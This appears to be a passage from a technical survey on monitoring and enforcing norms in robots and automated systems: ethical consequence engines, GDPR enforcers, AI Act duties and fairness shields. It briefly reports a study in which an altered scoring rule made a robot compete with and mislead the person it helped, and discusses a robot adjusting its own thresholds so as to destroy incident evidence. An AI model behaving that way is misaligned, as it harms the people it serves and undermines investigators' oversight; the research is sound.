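### What a commitment rule would change

Running the engine less often would be a poor remedy, because the restarts correct its errors. The simulation assumes that a stand-in robot will continue in a straight line at its present speed, which no real robot does perfectly. Each cycle starts from newly measured positions, so the error shrinks as the rescuer approaches.

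A commitment rule would keep the restarts but stop the rescuer from switching targets partway through a rescue. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) gives a general rule of this kind, in which an agent pursues a goal until it has achieved it, the goal has become impossible or time has run out. The rescuer would then keep adjusting its path to the first stand-in and ignore the second until the first was safe. This would probably have saved one stand-in in most of the 14 failed runs. It would still have allowed the three double rescues, because in those the rescuer dealt with one stand-in quickly and then turned to the other.

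The drawback is that the robot commits itself at the greatest distance, when its predictions are least accurate. It would also keep heading towards one person if three others started walking towards the hole a second later. Alternatively, the robot could switch only when the new option is better by a set margin. It would then switch to help three people instead of one, but not for a difference of a few centimetres. Someone would have to choose the margin, and a robot with a large margin would behave much like a fully committed one.

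Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the stand-ins but decided against it because they thought ethicists should make that decision. They have a fair point about who deserves priority, but a robot can commit to a target without ranking people. It could pick one at random and stick with the choice, which would give both the same chance and avoid most of the cases in which neither survives.

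### Proving what the robot will choose

Because thirty-three runs cannot cover every situation, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine for model checking, a method that explores every state a model can reach. The physical arena has far too many states for this, so they used a five-by-five grid with one robot, two people and the hole in the centre.

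Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. They did prove, for each of the two people, that a person in danger never falls if the robot has a safe path to them. They point out that this should not hold in general, since two people may need help at once. It held on this grid only because the hole blocked the way to the second person whenever both were in danger.

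The grid also leaves out the cause of the wavering, because the robot in the model can move to any square in a single step and so loses no time when it changes target. A proof about this model therefore could not have revealed the fault behind the 14 failures. Bremner and colleagues later reported that the probabilities calculated from the grid were very different from the experimental results.

Their own design narrows the gap by checking the program that makes the choice, translated automatically into a form that the model checker accepts. In this design a separate ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that carries them out. If every proposed task would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points at which the robot could intercept her. The layer simulates all the options and compares them in a strict order:

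1. how far the person stays from danger;
2. how well the option fulfils an order from the person, if she has given one;
3. how far the robot itself stays from danger;
4. how long the robot would wait at the meeting point or how far it would have to walk.

A later criterion matters only if the options tie on the earlier ones. Two options tie on a criterion if both are good enough, so a small change in a sensor reading does not alter the choice between two safe options.

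Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, with one again standing in for a person. In one experiment, the stand-in walked towards a dangerous object, and the rescuer could go to that object, a safe one, or one of the three meeting points. Going to either object or the last meeting point would have let the stand-in come within 1.5 m of the danger. The other two meeting points tied on the first criterion, so the rescuer chose the one that was safer for itself. In another experiment, the stand-in also ordered the rescuer to go to the dangerous object. The rescuer first blocked the stand-in's path and then obeyed, because an order outranks the robot's own safety.

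In all five experiments, the robot behaved as the rules require. Bremner and colleagues describe only one trial of each, which they call representative of several, so there are no success rates to compare with the earlier 33 runs. They also never put two stand-ins in danger at once. In that situation this robot might also switch back and forth between them, because the layer still re-evaluates its options about once a second and its rules don't favour the task already under way.

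For the proofs, the model checker gave the decision module every possible combination of comparison results and tested whether its choice always respected Asimov's laws. This took less than a minute per law with two options, but with three, Bremner and colleagues stopped the computation after a week. They then assumed that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. With this assumption, the proofs took 64 to 77 hours each and covered 1.7 million states.

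They argue that three options are enough because the planner adds three, but the rescuer in the experiments chose among five. The result probably extends to five, since the module compares options in pairs, but nobody has proved it. The proofs also do not cover the simulation's predictions. If the simulation wrongly shows the person heading for the safe object, the module will reason correctly from that prediction and conclude that she needs no help.

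The assumption of consistency could also fail once the robot is in service. Bremner and colleagues suggest a runtime monitor that would check the assumptions behind a proof while the robot operates and react when one no longer holds. Their layer includes a recorder that logs each option, its scores and the rule used to choose between them, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision.

Simulating actions first doesn't protect people if somebody changes the rules the robot uses to score them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) changed one line of the scoring in a similar robot, and it began to compete with the person it had been helping. A different change made it mislead her. By 2018 Winfield had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots, as he wrote in *why ethical robots might not be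 such a good idea after all* on Robohub.

### Agents that check their own behaviour

A consequence engine is only as reliable as its model of the world, and many systems have no such model. Costantini proposes a method that does not need one, for agents written in logic-based programming languages. The designer adds checks to the agent's own program.

Some agents check an action just before taking it, and go ahead only if it is acceptable in both their current situation and their role. In Costantini's example, shooting an enemy is acceptable in a video game, unless small children are watching. In real life, a citizen who meets a criminal may shout or call the police. The designer has to define what "ethical" means, so the rules can refer to any ethical theory.

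Other checks run at regular intervals. Each specifies a condition in temporal logic, the period in which it must hold, how often to check it and, optionally, a repair. For example, an agent that manages a limited resource such as water must never let the stock fall below a threshold, and it blocks further consumption if the stock does. Another check makes the agent drop any goal that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve. Costantini intends this for agents that learn, since they may form goals that nobody foresaw. A monitor outside the agent would detect such a goal only once the agent acted on it.

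Costantini acknowledges that a breach can occur between two checks, and recommends checking more often or setting a more cautious threshold. If an agent checks every ten minutes and can use 5 litres a minute, the threshold has to be at least 50 litres above the true minimum. That margin is a simple prediction of how much the agent could use before the next check.

Building the checks into the agent also has a disadvantage, because a fault in the agent's program may disable them, whereas engineers can test and verify a separate layer on its own. But an agent that can inspect its own goals could catch a problem that the consequence engine missed. In the trial with two stand-ins, each choice followed from the scores, and the failure appeared only in the sequence of choices. A constraint on that sequence, such as a limit on how often the robot may change its target before completing a rescue,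 would have detected the wavering within a few seconds.

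## Data-protection and AI law: what a program can enforce and what it can only record

The developers of the care robot and the rescuer robot chose the rules their machines follow. Developers who implement a law have to take its wording as it is, including the parts that no sensor can check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, is a good test case because it covers the camera images, heart rates and meal records that a care system collects.

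François Hublet, David Basin and Srđan Krstić at ETH Zurich have written parts of the GDPR as formulas and built programs that enforce them. In *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), they count nearly €3 billion in fines between July 2018 and May 2023, yet violations remain common. Audits and fines come after a violation, so the researchers want software that prevents it.

How far software can do this depends on the norm. Three examples from the GDPR give three different answers:

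- Use personal data only with the person's current consent. A program can enforce this by blocking the use.
- Delete personal data within a set time of a request. A program can enforce this by causing the deletion before the deadline.
- Process personal data only for a legitimate purpose. A program can record what purpose somebody claimed, but it cannot check the claim.

### Consent and deletion as formulas

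The temporal logic of the care-home example described one resident and one camera. Metric first-order temporal logic keeps the time limits and adds variables, so that one formula can cover every user and every piece of data. It also has operators that refer to the past:

- ◆*p*, "once *p*": *p* holds now or held at some earlier point.
- *p* S *q*, "*p* since *q*": *q* holds now or held at some earlier point, and *p* has held at every point after that.

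Let *d* be a piece of data of category *c* that belongs to user *u*. With ∀ for "for every", the first two norms become:

- □ ∀*c*,*d*,*u* (use(*c*,*d*,*u*) → (¬revoke(*u*,*c*) S consent(*u*,*c*)))
- □ ∀*c*,*d*,*u* (request(*c*,*d*,*u*) → ◇≤30 days delete(*c*,*d*,*u*))

The first formula allows the system to use a piece of data only if the data's owner has consented to the use of that category of data and has not since revoked consent. The second requires the system to delete the data within 30 days of every deletion request. Both follow formulas in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024), but the first omits an exception discussed below.

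Their enforcer, WhyEnf, sorts events into three groups. It can suppress a use and cause a deletion, but it can only observe consent, revocation and requests, because those are the user's decisions. Suppose the data are the glucose readings from a patient's smartwatch in the rehabilitation centre:

| Day | Event | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She consents to the use of her glucose data | Records it |
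| 5 | The software tries to use the data | Allows it |
| 10 | She requests deletion | Notes that the data must be gone by day 40 |
| 15 | The software tries to use the data | Allows it, because her consent still stands |
| 20 | She revokes her consent | Records it |
| 25 | The software tries to use the data | Suppresses the use |
| 26–39 | None | Waits |
| 40 | None | Causes the deletion just before day 41 begins |

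The deletion follows the worked example in the 2024 paper, where a request also arrives at time 10. Before every tick of the clock, the enforcer calculates how much time remains, and it orders the deletion only when none is left. The enforcer is "proactive" because it can act without a triggering event. An earlier tool, EnfPoly, could only react to events.

The formulas are also looser than a patient might expect, because they let the software use her data on day 15 of the trace, after she has asked it to delete them. *Enforcing the GDPR* also formalises the GDPR's separate right to restrict processing. If the patient had exercised that right on day 10, the enforcer would have blocked the use on day 15.

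Waiting until day 40 is also questionable. The GDPR requires a response "without undue delay" and within one month at the latest. Hublet, Basin and Krstić give one formula for deleting at once and another for waiting, and consider the first probably closer to the spirit of the law. The one-month limit is also not a fixed number of days. In most years, a request made on 1 February falls due on 1 March, 28 days later, so an enforcer that waits 30 days would miss the deadline by two days.

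### Halting, blocking and causing

An enforcer with fewer powers could not have handled this trace. An enforcer that can only monitor a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties (Schneider, *Enforceable Security Policies*, 2000).

An enforcer must decide from the events so far whether to stop a program. If it must never stop a program that could still comply, it may stop the program only when every possible continuation would break the rule. If every violation of a rule reaches such a point, the rule is by definition a safety property.

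Stopping the program on day 25 would have protected the patient's consent, though it might also have ended her exercise session. It would have been useless to stop it on day 40, because her data would still have been on the disk.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied enforcers that can also suppress individual events and insert new ones, which lets them enforce some norms that are not safety properties. Suppose a clinic must eventually obtain consent for every record it collects. No finite trace breaks this norm, since the consent could still arrive. An enforcer can still guarantee the norm by holding each record back until consent arrives, so the clinic never collects a record without consent.

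Such buffering works only if the rest of the system can wait, and a robot that needs a glucose reading immediately cannot wait a week for it. Hublet, Lima and colleagues call this buffering unrealistic in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) and note that later research dropped it.

Some events are beyond any enforcer's control. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish controllable actions, which an enforcer can prevent, from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two norms:

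- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of every request.

The login norm and the delivery norm are both safety properties, but an enforcer that can only halt the system can enforce only the login norm, by stopping the system before a forbidden login. Under the delivery norm, the system still complies after three ticks without a delivery, so the enforcer has no reason to stop it. The next tick breaks the norm, and the enforcer cannot stop time. To be enforceable by halting, a norm must therefore be a safety property, and every violation must also become final at an event that the enforcer could have prevented.

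The 30-day deletion norm fails this test because the start of day 41 violates it. WhyEnf can enforce the norm only because it can cause a deletion. If the data were on an offline backup tape, the same formula would be unenforceable.

No algorithm can decide for every formula in this logic whether it is enforceable. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) proves that, within a large class of safety formulas, a formula is enforceable exactly when it is equivalent to one in a simpler form that a program can recognise. WhyEnf uses a broader set of typing rules, which accept only enforceable formulas, and it suggests repairs for those it rejects.

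A person needs to check the tool's suggestions. Hublet, Lima and colleagues consider an enforcer that can observe uses of data but not suppress them. The tool reports that a simple version of the consent norm is then unenforceable. It suggests making uses suppressable or, failing that, letting the enforcer cause consent events or claims of a legal ground. Each option would satisfy the formula, but an enforcer that produced the patient's consent itself would defeat the purpose of the law.

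### Purposes and legal grounds

The third norm is harder because no event shows why somebody uses data. The software might read the same glucose value to plan a meal or to help an insurer set a premium, and the trace can look identical in both cases.

WebTTC+, the system in *Enforcing the GDPR*, can partly enforce purpose limits on personal data. It requires developers to label every output of a web application with a purpose, which in the test applications is service, analytics or marketing. A browser extension attaches an identifier to each piece of data a user enters, and WebTTC+ passes these identifiers on to everything the application computes from that data. If a patient has consented only to "service", WebTTC+ blocks any marketing output that her data influenced, even if the output contains only an average or a score.

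WebTTC+ therefore enforces a norm about labels. If a developer labels an advertisement "service", the enforcer lets it through, and nothing in the trace shows that the label is false.

Legal grounds cause a similar problem. The GDPR allows some processing without consent if the organisation has another legal ground, so the full formula for the consent norm has an alternative (∨ means "or"):

- □ ∀*c*,*d*,*u* (use(*c*,*d*,*u*) → (◆legal_ground(*u*,*d*) ∨ (¬revoke(*u*,*c*) S consent(*u*,*c*))))

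If the rehabilitation centre had claimed a legal ground before day 25, the enforcer would have allowed the use despite the revocation. Hublet and colleagues say that no program can check whether such a claim is valid. WebTTC+ records the claim, and the user can object to it afterwards.

Once a user objects, the enforcer blocks every later use of that piece of data. An earlier formalisation by Basin and two other researchers let an application override the objection by claiming the same ground again. The new formula prevents this, but as written it also keeps blocking the data if the user later consents.

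Data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should process only the data it needs, fails for a different reason. Here researchers did find a formula, which requires that the system eventually uses whatever it collects:

- □ ∀*c*,*d*,*u* (collect(*c*,*d*,*u*) → ◇use(*c*,*d*,*u*))

To guarantee this, the enforcer would have to prevent all collection or force the system to use the data. It could do neither in the 2024 case study, where it could only observe collection and suppress uses. The formula also represents the principle poorly, because a single pointless use of the data satisfies it.

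### When two enforceable norms conflict

A program may be able to enforce two norms separately but not together. In the simplest case, one norm requires an event that the other forbids. WhyEnf's typing rules exclude this case by letting the enforcer cause or suppress a given type of event, but not both.

The rules do not help when one act appears in the trace as two types of event. Suppose a nurse's note describes a quarrel between two residents, and one of them asks to see all data about herself. Her right of access requires the system to show her the note, but the other resident's rights forbid this if he has not consented. In WebTTC+, granting access is an event that the enforcer causes and using data is an event that it suppresses, so the formulas look compatible, even though showing her the note both grants her access and uses his data.

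Hublet, Basin and Krstić give consent priority. WebTTC+ copies everything that contains the first resident's data into a separate table, records that it has granted access, and then shows her only what she can see without violating anyone else's consent. This is cautious, but it makes the record misleading. Access is recorded as granted even if the system withheld the whole note, so a monitor that reads only the trace would find no breach of her right. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to compare what residents requested with what they saw.

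### What the tests measured

WebTTC+ covers the use of data according to consent and purpose, and the rights to access, correct and erase data and to restrict or object to its processing. When the system erases data, it also notifies other organisations that received it. Its developers rebuilt three web applications on it: a microblog, a conference manager and a health-record manager. Privacy-specific code made up less than 10% of each application, or between 10% and 15% if page templates are excluded.

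Ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, at most about ten times as long as in versions without enforcement. Waiting for the enforcer's verdict took 70% to 90% of that time. The tests ran on a laptop, so they give little indication of how fast enforcement would be in a service with millions of users.

Hublet, Basin and Krstić also compared their coverage with a public database of GDPR fines. The articles that their system addresses, at least in part, appear in 66% of the recorded violations, which they call a rough upper estimate. The system would surely have prevented a smaller share, because some of those articles concern the lawfulness of processing, where a violation may depend on whether a claimed legal ground was valid. Among the provisions the system does not cover, security appears in 22% of cases and data minimisation in 10%.

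The developers tested WhyEnf on a log from a real organisation, with 5,630 events over 515 days. They had no access to the system itself, so they replayed the log at high speed and had to decide what its entries meant in GDPR terms. For example, they treated every "abort" as both a revocation of consent and a deletion request. The test is therefore better evidence of speed than of legal compliance.

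WhyEnf could enforce six of the seven norms tested, all except data minimisation. One of the six, which requires the system to delete collected data eventually, first had to be given a deadline. The full consent norm was the slowest, with a worst delay of 96 milliseconds at an average of 51 events per second. The deletion norm had a worst delay of 19 milliseconds at about 630 events per second. EnfPoly was much faster on the consent norm, with a worst delay of 1 millisecond at about 6,500 events per second, but it cannot enforce deadlines as WhyEnf does.

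A successor called EnfGuard narrows this gap. Hublet and colleagues report that it runs up to 30 times faster than earlier work and handles 1,000 to 10,000 events per second across six benchmarks. It can also count and average events. One example rule raises an alert when a data centre's servers reboot unexpectedly often within half an hour.

The guarantees behind these tools depend on timing. The enforcer must see events in the order in which they happen, and it must finish its work between two ticks of the clock:

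*t* > δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E

Here *t* is the time between ticks, δ_S the time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, δ_SE the time for a message in one direction, and δ_E the enforcer's delay, each in the worst case. A deadline in days is much longer than these times. The order of events is the bigger problem in a care home, where devices may not share a clock. If the patient makes a revocation on their phone before a use, but it reaches the enforcer after that use, the enforcer will have allowed something it should have blocked.

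### The AI Act's monitoring duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also regulates systems while they run, but it relies much more on people. Its main monitoring duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The "provider" develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

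| Duty | Articles | What the Act requires | Who corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 12, 19, 26 | The system records events automatically; providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | People who later read the logs |
| Human oversight | 14, 26 | Trained people can understand, override and stop the system | The person overseeing it |
| Deployer monitoring | 26 | The deployer watches the system in operation and reports risks | The deployer, by suspending use |
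| Post-market monitoring | 72 | The provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | The provider, by repairing, withdrawing or recalling the system |
| Incident reports | 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | The provider and the authorities |

The EU AI Act requires only the logging to be automatic and leaves every correction to people. A program could still take over some of this work. For example, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces, Article 14 generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A program can block the action until two different accounts have confirmed the match, but it cannot check whether either person looked at the picture.

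Incident reports have a deadline, like deletion requests, but a program has more trouble detecting when the period starts. A deletion request is an event in the trace, whereas the 15 days for an incident report run from when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident. The duty to report arises when the provider establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. A program could send a reminder on day 14, or even a draft report, but only after somebody has made that judgment. The limit is shorter in the gravest cases, such as ten days for a death.

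Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains the delay by pointing to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the bulk of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III now apply from these dates:

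- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, previously 2 August 2026;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

The duties on logging, human oversight and deployer monitoring are in Chapter III, so they follow these dates. Post-market monitoring and incident reporting are in Chapter IX, and White & Case read the delay as limited to Chapter III. On that reading, both Chapter IX duties have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's original general application date. But Chapter III also contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much providers have to monitor or report before December 2027.

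The rules for a care robot are also uncertain. The amendment takes machinery off the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules and leaves the AI requirements for machinery to further legislation. The rules that apply may therefore depend largely on whether the robot counts as a medical device or as a machine.

Once the logging duty applies, it may conflict with the deletion norm. If the patient's glucose readings are in the robot's logs, an enforcer following the 30-day formula would delete them months before the six-month retention period ends. The GDPR exempts data from deletion when an organisation needs it to meet a legal obligation, while the AI Act's retention period applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. Lawyers must decide which exception applies, and developers must then write that decision into the formula.

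Automatic correction can also interfere with an investigation. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A robot that adjusts its own thresholds minutes after injuring a patient could destroy evidence of what caused the injury, unless it first saves its earlier settings.

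## Automated decisions monitored for unfair treatment of groups

A program can enforce consent by checking each use of data separately, but it can check equal treatment only by looking for a pattern over hundreds or thousands of decisions. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, the refusal alone does not show that the software disadvantages women, because it refuses men too. The monitor therefore has to count decisions and allow for chance, and it reports an estimate with a margin of error instead of "satisfied" or "violated".

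### Two measures that can conflict

The simplest measure is demographic parity, which compares the acceptance rates of two groups:

gap = P(accepted | group A) − P(accepted | group B)

The bar means "given". If the bank accepts 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, the gap is 15 percentage points.

A rival measure, equal opportunity, makes the same comparison only among people who merit acceptance, which in lending means those who would repay. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 80 in group A but only 40 in group B would repay. Even a bank that could predict repayment perfectly would have to choose between the two measures:

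| Policy | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay, and nobody else | 80 | 40 | 40 points | 0 |
| Lend to 60 in each group, starting with those who would repay | 60 | 60 | 0 | 25 points |

Under the second policy, all 40 good borrowers in group B get a loan, but only 60 of the 80 in group A do.

The conflict also occurs with real data. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers (programs that sort people into categories) to predict income from the standard Adult data set. A training method that penalises unequal acceptance rates cut the parity gap between women and men from 16.5 points to 0.2, but the equal-opportunity gap rose from 9.6 points to 32.8.

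Equal opportunity is also harder to monitor, because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, address this with Bayes' rule. For each group, they multiply the acceptance rate by the repayment rate among accepted applicants, then divide by the share of the whole group that would repay. The bank has to get that share from another source, and any error in it distorts the measure.

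### An estimate after every decision

The monitors of Henzinger and colleagues read the stream of decisions and need no access to the decision program's internals. They keep a few counts and update an estimate and a confidence interval after each new event. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.

One version gets its margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from the true value. For the acceptance rate of one group after *n* decisions, the margin is:

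ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence. After 200 decisions, ε = √(3.689/400) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points either way. If the bank has accepted 120 of 200 applicants from a group, its true acceptance rate for that group could be from about 50% to 70%.

To estimate the gap, the monitor pairs each decision about group A with one about group B. It scores the pair 1 if only the applicant from A was successful, −1 if only the applicant from B was, and 0 otherwise, and then averages the scores. Since the scores span two units instead of one, the margin doubles:

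| Decisions per group | Margin for one group's rate | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| 738 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 2,951 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 11,805 | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |

Measuring the gap to within five points takes about 2,950 decisions per group. With that margin, a measured gap of five points has an interval from 0 to 10, so the monitor can barely rule out equal treatment. To reliably distinguish a true five-point gap from zero, the monitor needs a margin of 2.5 points, which takes four times as many decisions.

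These numbers are somewhat high, and Henzinger and colleagues expect more specialised mathematics to reduce them. Applying the same inequality to the two groups as separate samples, instead of pairing their decisions, already halves the numbers, to about 1,480 decisions per group for a five-point margin. Halving the margin still requires four times as many decisions.

Small groups are the main difficulty. In Bank Marketing, another standard data set, the smaller age group makes up 2.6% of the records. At that rate, it would take about 114,000 decisions to get 2,951 about the smaller group, but the data set has only 41,188 records.

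In simulations of a bank making loans and a college admitting students, each update took less than a millisecond on a 2017 laptop, so computing time is not an obstacle. The estimates centred on the true values when the model's assumptions held, but the simulations do not show how well those assumptions fit a real bank.

The most important assumption is that the decision program does not change. If the bank retrains it in June, the counts from May come from a program that is no longer in use. Decisions can also change the population, for instance when refused applicants fall into debt and look worse the next time they apply. *Runtime monitoring of dynamic fairness properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) extends monitoring to such feedback.

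The 95% probability of a correct interval applies to each update separately, so a monitor that checks after every decision has 10,000 chances to give a wrong interval over 10,000 decisions, and it may eventually raise an alarm about a fair system. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) adds monitors whose intervals are all correct together with 95% probability. These intervals are wider, so the monitor needs more decisions to detect the same gap, but they are safer if an alarm automatically triggers a correction.

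Practical tools are only now appearing. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) found in *FairMon* that the available tools had critical shortcomings for monitoring fairness because nobody had designed them for it. They added operators for conditional probabilities to an existing monitoring language so that engineers can write measures such as demographic parity concisely. They also see such monitoring as a way to provide the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires.

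### Adding up the counts from many devices

Suppose a company runs 75 care homes, and a device in each home decides which calls for help go straight to a nurse and which wait in a queue. The company wants to know whether calls from residents who speak the local language (group A) go straight to a nurse more often than calls from those who don't (group B). Each home handles 40 calls a month from each group.

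After a month, the margin of error for the gap in a single home is 43 points, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it to five points would take more than six years, and the software would probably have changed several times by then. If the counts from all 75 homes are combined, the margin falls to five points in the first month.

Adding the counts can also reveal a gap that no single device could detect:

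| | Group A put through | Group B put through | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 |
| Home 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 0 |
| Both | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) | 48 points |

Each home treats the groups equally, but most of group B lives in the home where calls usually wait. Cano and colleagues construct a more extreme case from two periods of time, and the same arithmetic applies to two devices. The company therefore has to add up the counts from each home, because averaging the homes' gaps would give zero. The combined counts don't explain the gap, though. Home 2 may have too few nurses, and someone has to decide whether the norm covers that.

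Pooling reduces privacy. To count by group, each device must record which group a resident belongs to, even if it has no other use for that information. If the groups are ethnic, this is among the most sensitive kinds of data under the GDPR. Small totals can also expose individuals. If only one resident of a home belongs to group B, and the home's count for that group goes from 3 of 5 to 3 of 6 overnight, anyone who reads the totals can tell that her call had to wait.

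Adding random errors to the counts can hide such changes. Suppose each home adds an error, typically of two calls, to every count before sending it. This shifts a single home's rates by five to seven points, but across 75 homes the errors largely cancel and shift the pooled rates by less than one point. The protection is weaker for a resident who calls thirty times a month, because an error of two cannot hide thirty calls.

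Alternatively, the devices can mask their counts with random numbers that cancel in the sum, so that the company learns only the total. But then the company cannot tell which home has the problem. It could also miss opposite biases in two homes, since a 20-point gap favouring group A in one can offset a 20-point gap favouring group B in the other.

### Shields that change decisions

The monitors described so far can only warn. A fairness shield is an enforcer placed between the classifier and the applicant, and it can reverse the classifier's recommendation. For each applicant, it receives the group, the recommendation and a numerical penalty for changing that recommendation. It must minimise the expected penalty while ensuring that the gap is within a bound at the end of a fixed period, for instance ten points after 100 decisions. Like the fall norm in the care home, this norm can be enforced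 only if it has a deadline.

Cano and colleagues compute the shield backwards from the end of the period. A complete record of 100 decisions has a future cost of zero if the gap is within the bound, and an infinite cost if it is not. For a shorter record τ, the expected future cost *v* is:

*v*(τ) = Σ θ(*x*) · min{ *v*(τ, keep), *v*(τ, change) + *c* }

The sum runs over every possible next applicant *x*, θ(*x*) is the probability that this applicant comes next, and *c* is the cost of changing the recommendation. For demographic parity, the order of past decisions does not matter, so the shield needs only the number of applicants and acceptances in each of the two groups. Computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

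Suppose that after 99 decisions the bank has accepted 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 24 of 49 from group B. The last applicant belongs to group B, and the classifier recommends refusal. Refusing her would leave the acceptance rates at 60% for group A and 48% for group B, and this 12-point gap has an infinite cost. Accepting her would raise group B's rate to 50% and reduce the gap to exactly ten points, so the shield accepts her.

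The guarantee holds for every run of a single period, even if the estimate of who will apply is wrong. A wrong estimate only makes the shield change more decisions than necessary.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four data sets: Adult, Bank Marketing, German Credit and COMPAS, which concerns reoffending. Without a shield, 44% of runs exceeded the bound for demographic parity and 65% exceeded the bound for equal opportunity, while no shielded run exceeded either bound. Under a ten-point bound, the shields reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than 9% for demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the loss varied far more and reached 52% to 60% on German Credit. The equal-opportunity tests were easier than real lending because the data sets contain the true outcome for everybody, including people the classifier rejects.

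Fairness is harder to maintain over several periods, because periods that are each fair can be unfair when combined, as with the two care homes. One solution is a "dynamic" shield, which computes a new plan at the start of each period from the whole history. It kept the gap within the bound in all the test runs, but its guarantee depends on enough people from each group applying, which happened in only about half of the equal-opportunity runs.

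Another solution, Static-BW, limits each group's acceptance rate instead of the gap. If both groups stay between 40% and 50% in every period, their overall rates also stay in that range, so the overall gap cannot exceed ten points. The same reasoning works for separate devices, so each care home could keep to the range without sending its counts anywhere, which would avoid the privacy problem. But with a range that narrow, the guarantee requires at least ten calls from each group per period. Static-BW also reduced accuracy by 6% to 12% in the parity tests, compared with 0.5% to 2% for the dynamic shield.

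### The applicant who comes last

The applicant in the example got her loan because she was the 100th applicant. If an equally qualified member of group B was the 30th, when the bank still had plenty of time to close the gap, the shield may have left the refusal unchanged. The norm for groups therefore conflicts with the norm that similar people should receive similar treatment. The shield cannot check this second norm because it has no access to the applicants' qualifications. In many countries, changing a decision because of someone's ethnicity or sex may also be unlawful discrimination.

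The shield may even correct gaps that arise by chance. Suppose a classifier accepts every applicant with a probability of 50%, whatever their group. With 50 applicants from each group, the gap in acceptance rates will still exceed ten points in 27% of periods. A monitor would find no evidence of bias in such a small sample, but a shield with a ten-point bound would change at least one applicant's decision. Cano and colleagues argue that regulators usually assess the actual decisions of a quarter or a year. That justifies enforcing the bound on actual results, but an applicant from group A whom the shield rejects to balance the figures is still worse off.

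*Fairness Shields* contains two partial answers. The cost of a change could depend on the classifier's confidence, so that the shield reverses borderline decisions and leaves clear ones alone. The applicants it treats differently would then at least be those the classifier was unsure about. The experiments did not test this, because every change had the same cost. Alternatively, the shield could correct only the recommendation and leave the decision to a human expert, who can consider the individual case. But the guarantee for the group is lost if the expert overrules the shield.

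Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, address the abruptness. Their example is a website that shows advertisements for two companies with equal bids, so each should get half the space. A simple shield does nothing until one company's share is about to pass 60%, and then it blocks every further advertisement that would take the share over the limit. An energy shield replaces an advertisement for the favoured company at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. One version uses this formula, where *x* is the first company's share:

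ζ(*x*) = 4(*x* − 0.5)²

The probability is 4% at a share of 60%, 16% at 70% and 64% at 90%. If the method were applied to loans, two similar applicants who came one after the other would have almost the same chance of a changed decision. One might still get the loan and the other not, but that would be because of a lottery, not a sudden switch in the rules.

Static-Fair is a shield that reuses the same plan in every period. The averages below are from tests on three of the same data sets, with a bound of 15 points and 500 decisions per run.

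| Shield | Decisions changed | Parity gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 5.9 | 7.2 points |
| Static-Fair | 23.5 | 3.6 points |
| Energy | 24.7 | 2.6 points |

The energy shield changed about four times as many decisions as the dynamic one and ended with a gap about a third as large. It therefore affects more people, but each one less abruptly. It keeps the gap within the bound only with high probability, whereas the earlier shields can guarantee this when their conditions hold.

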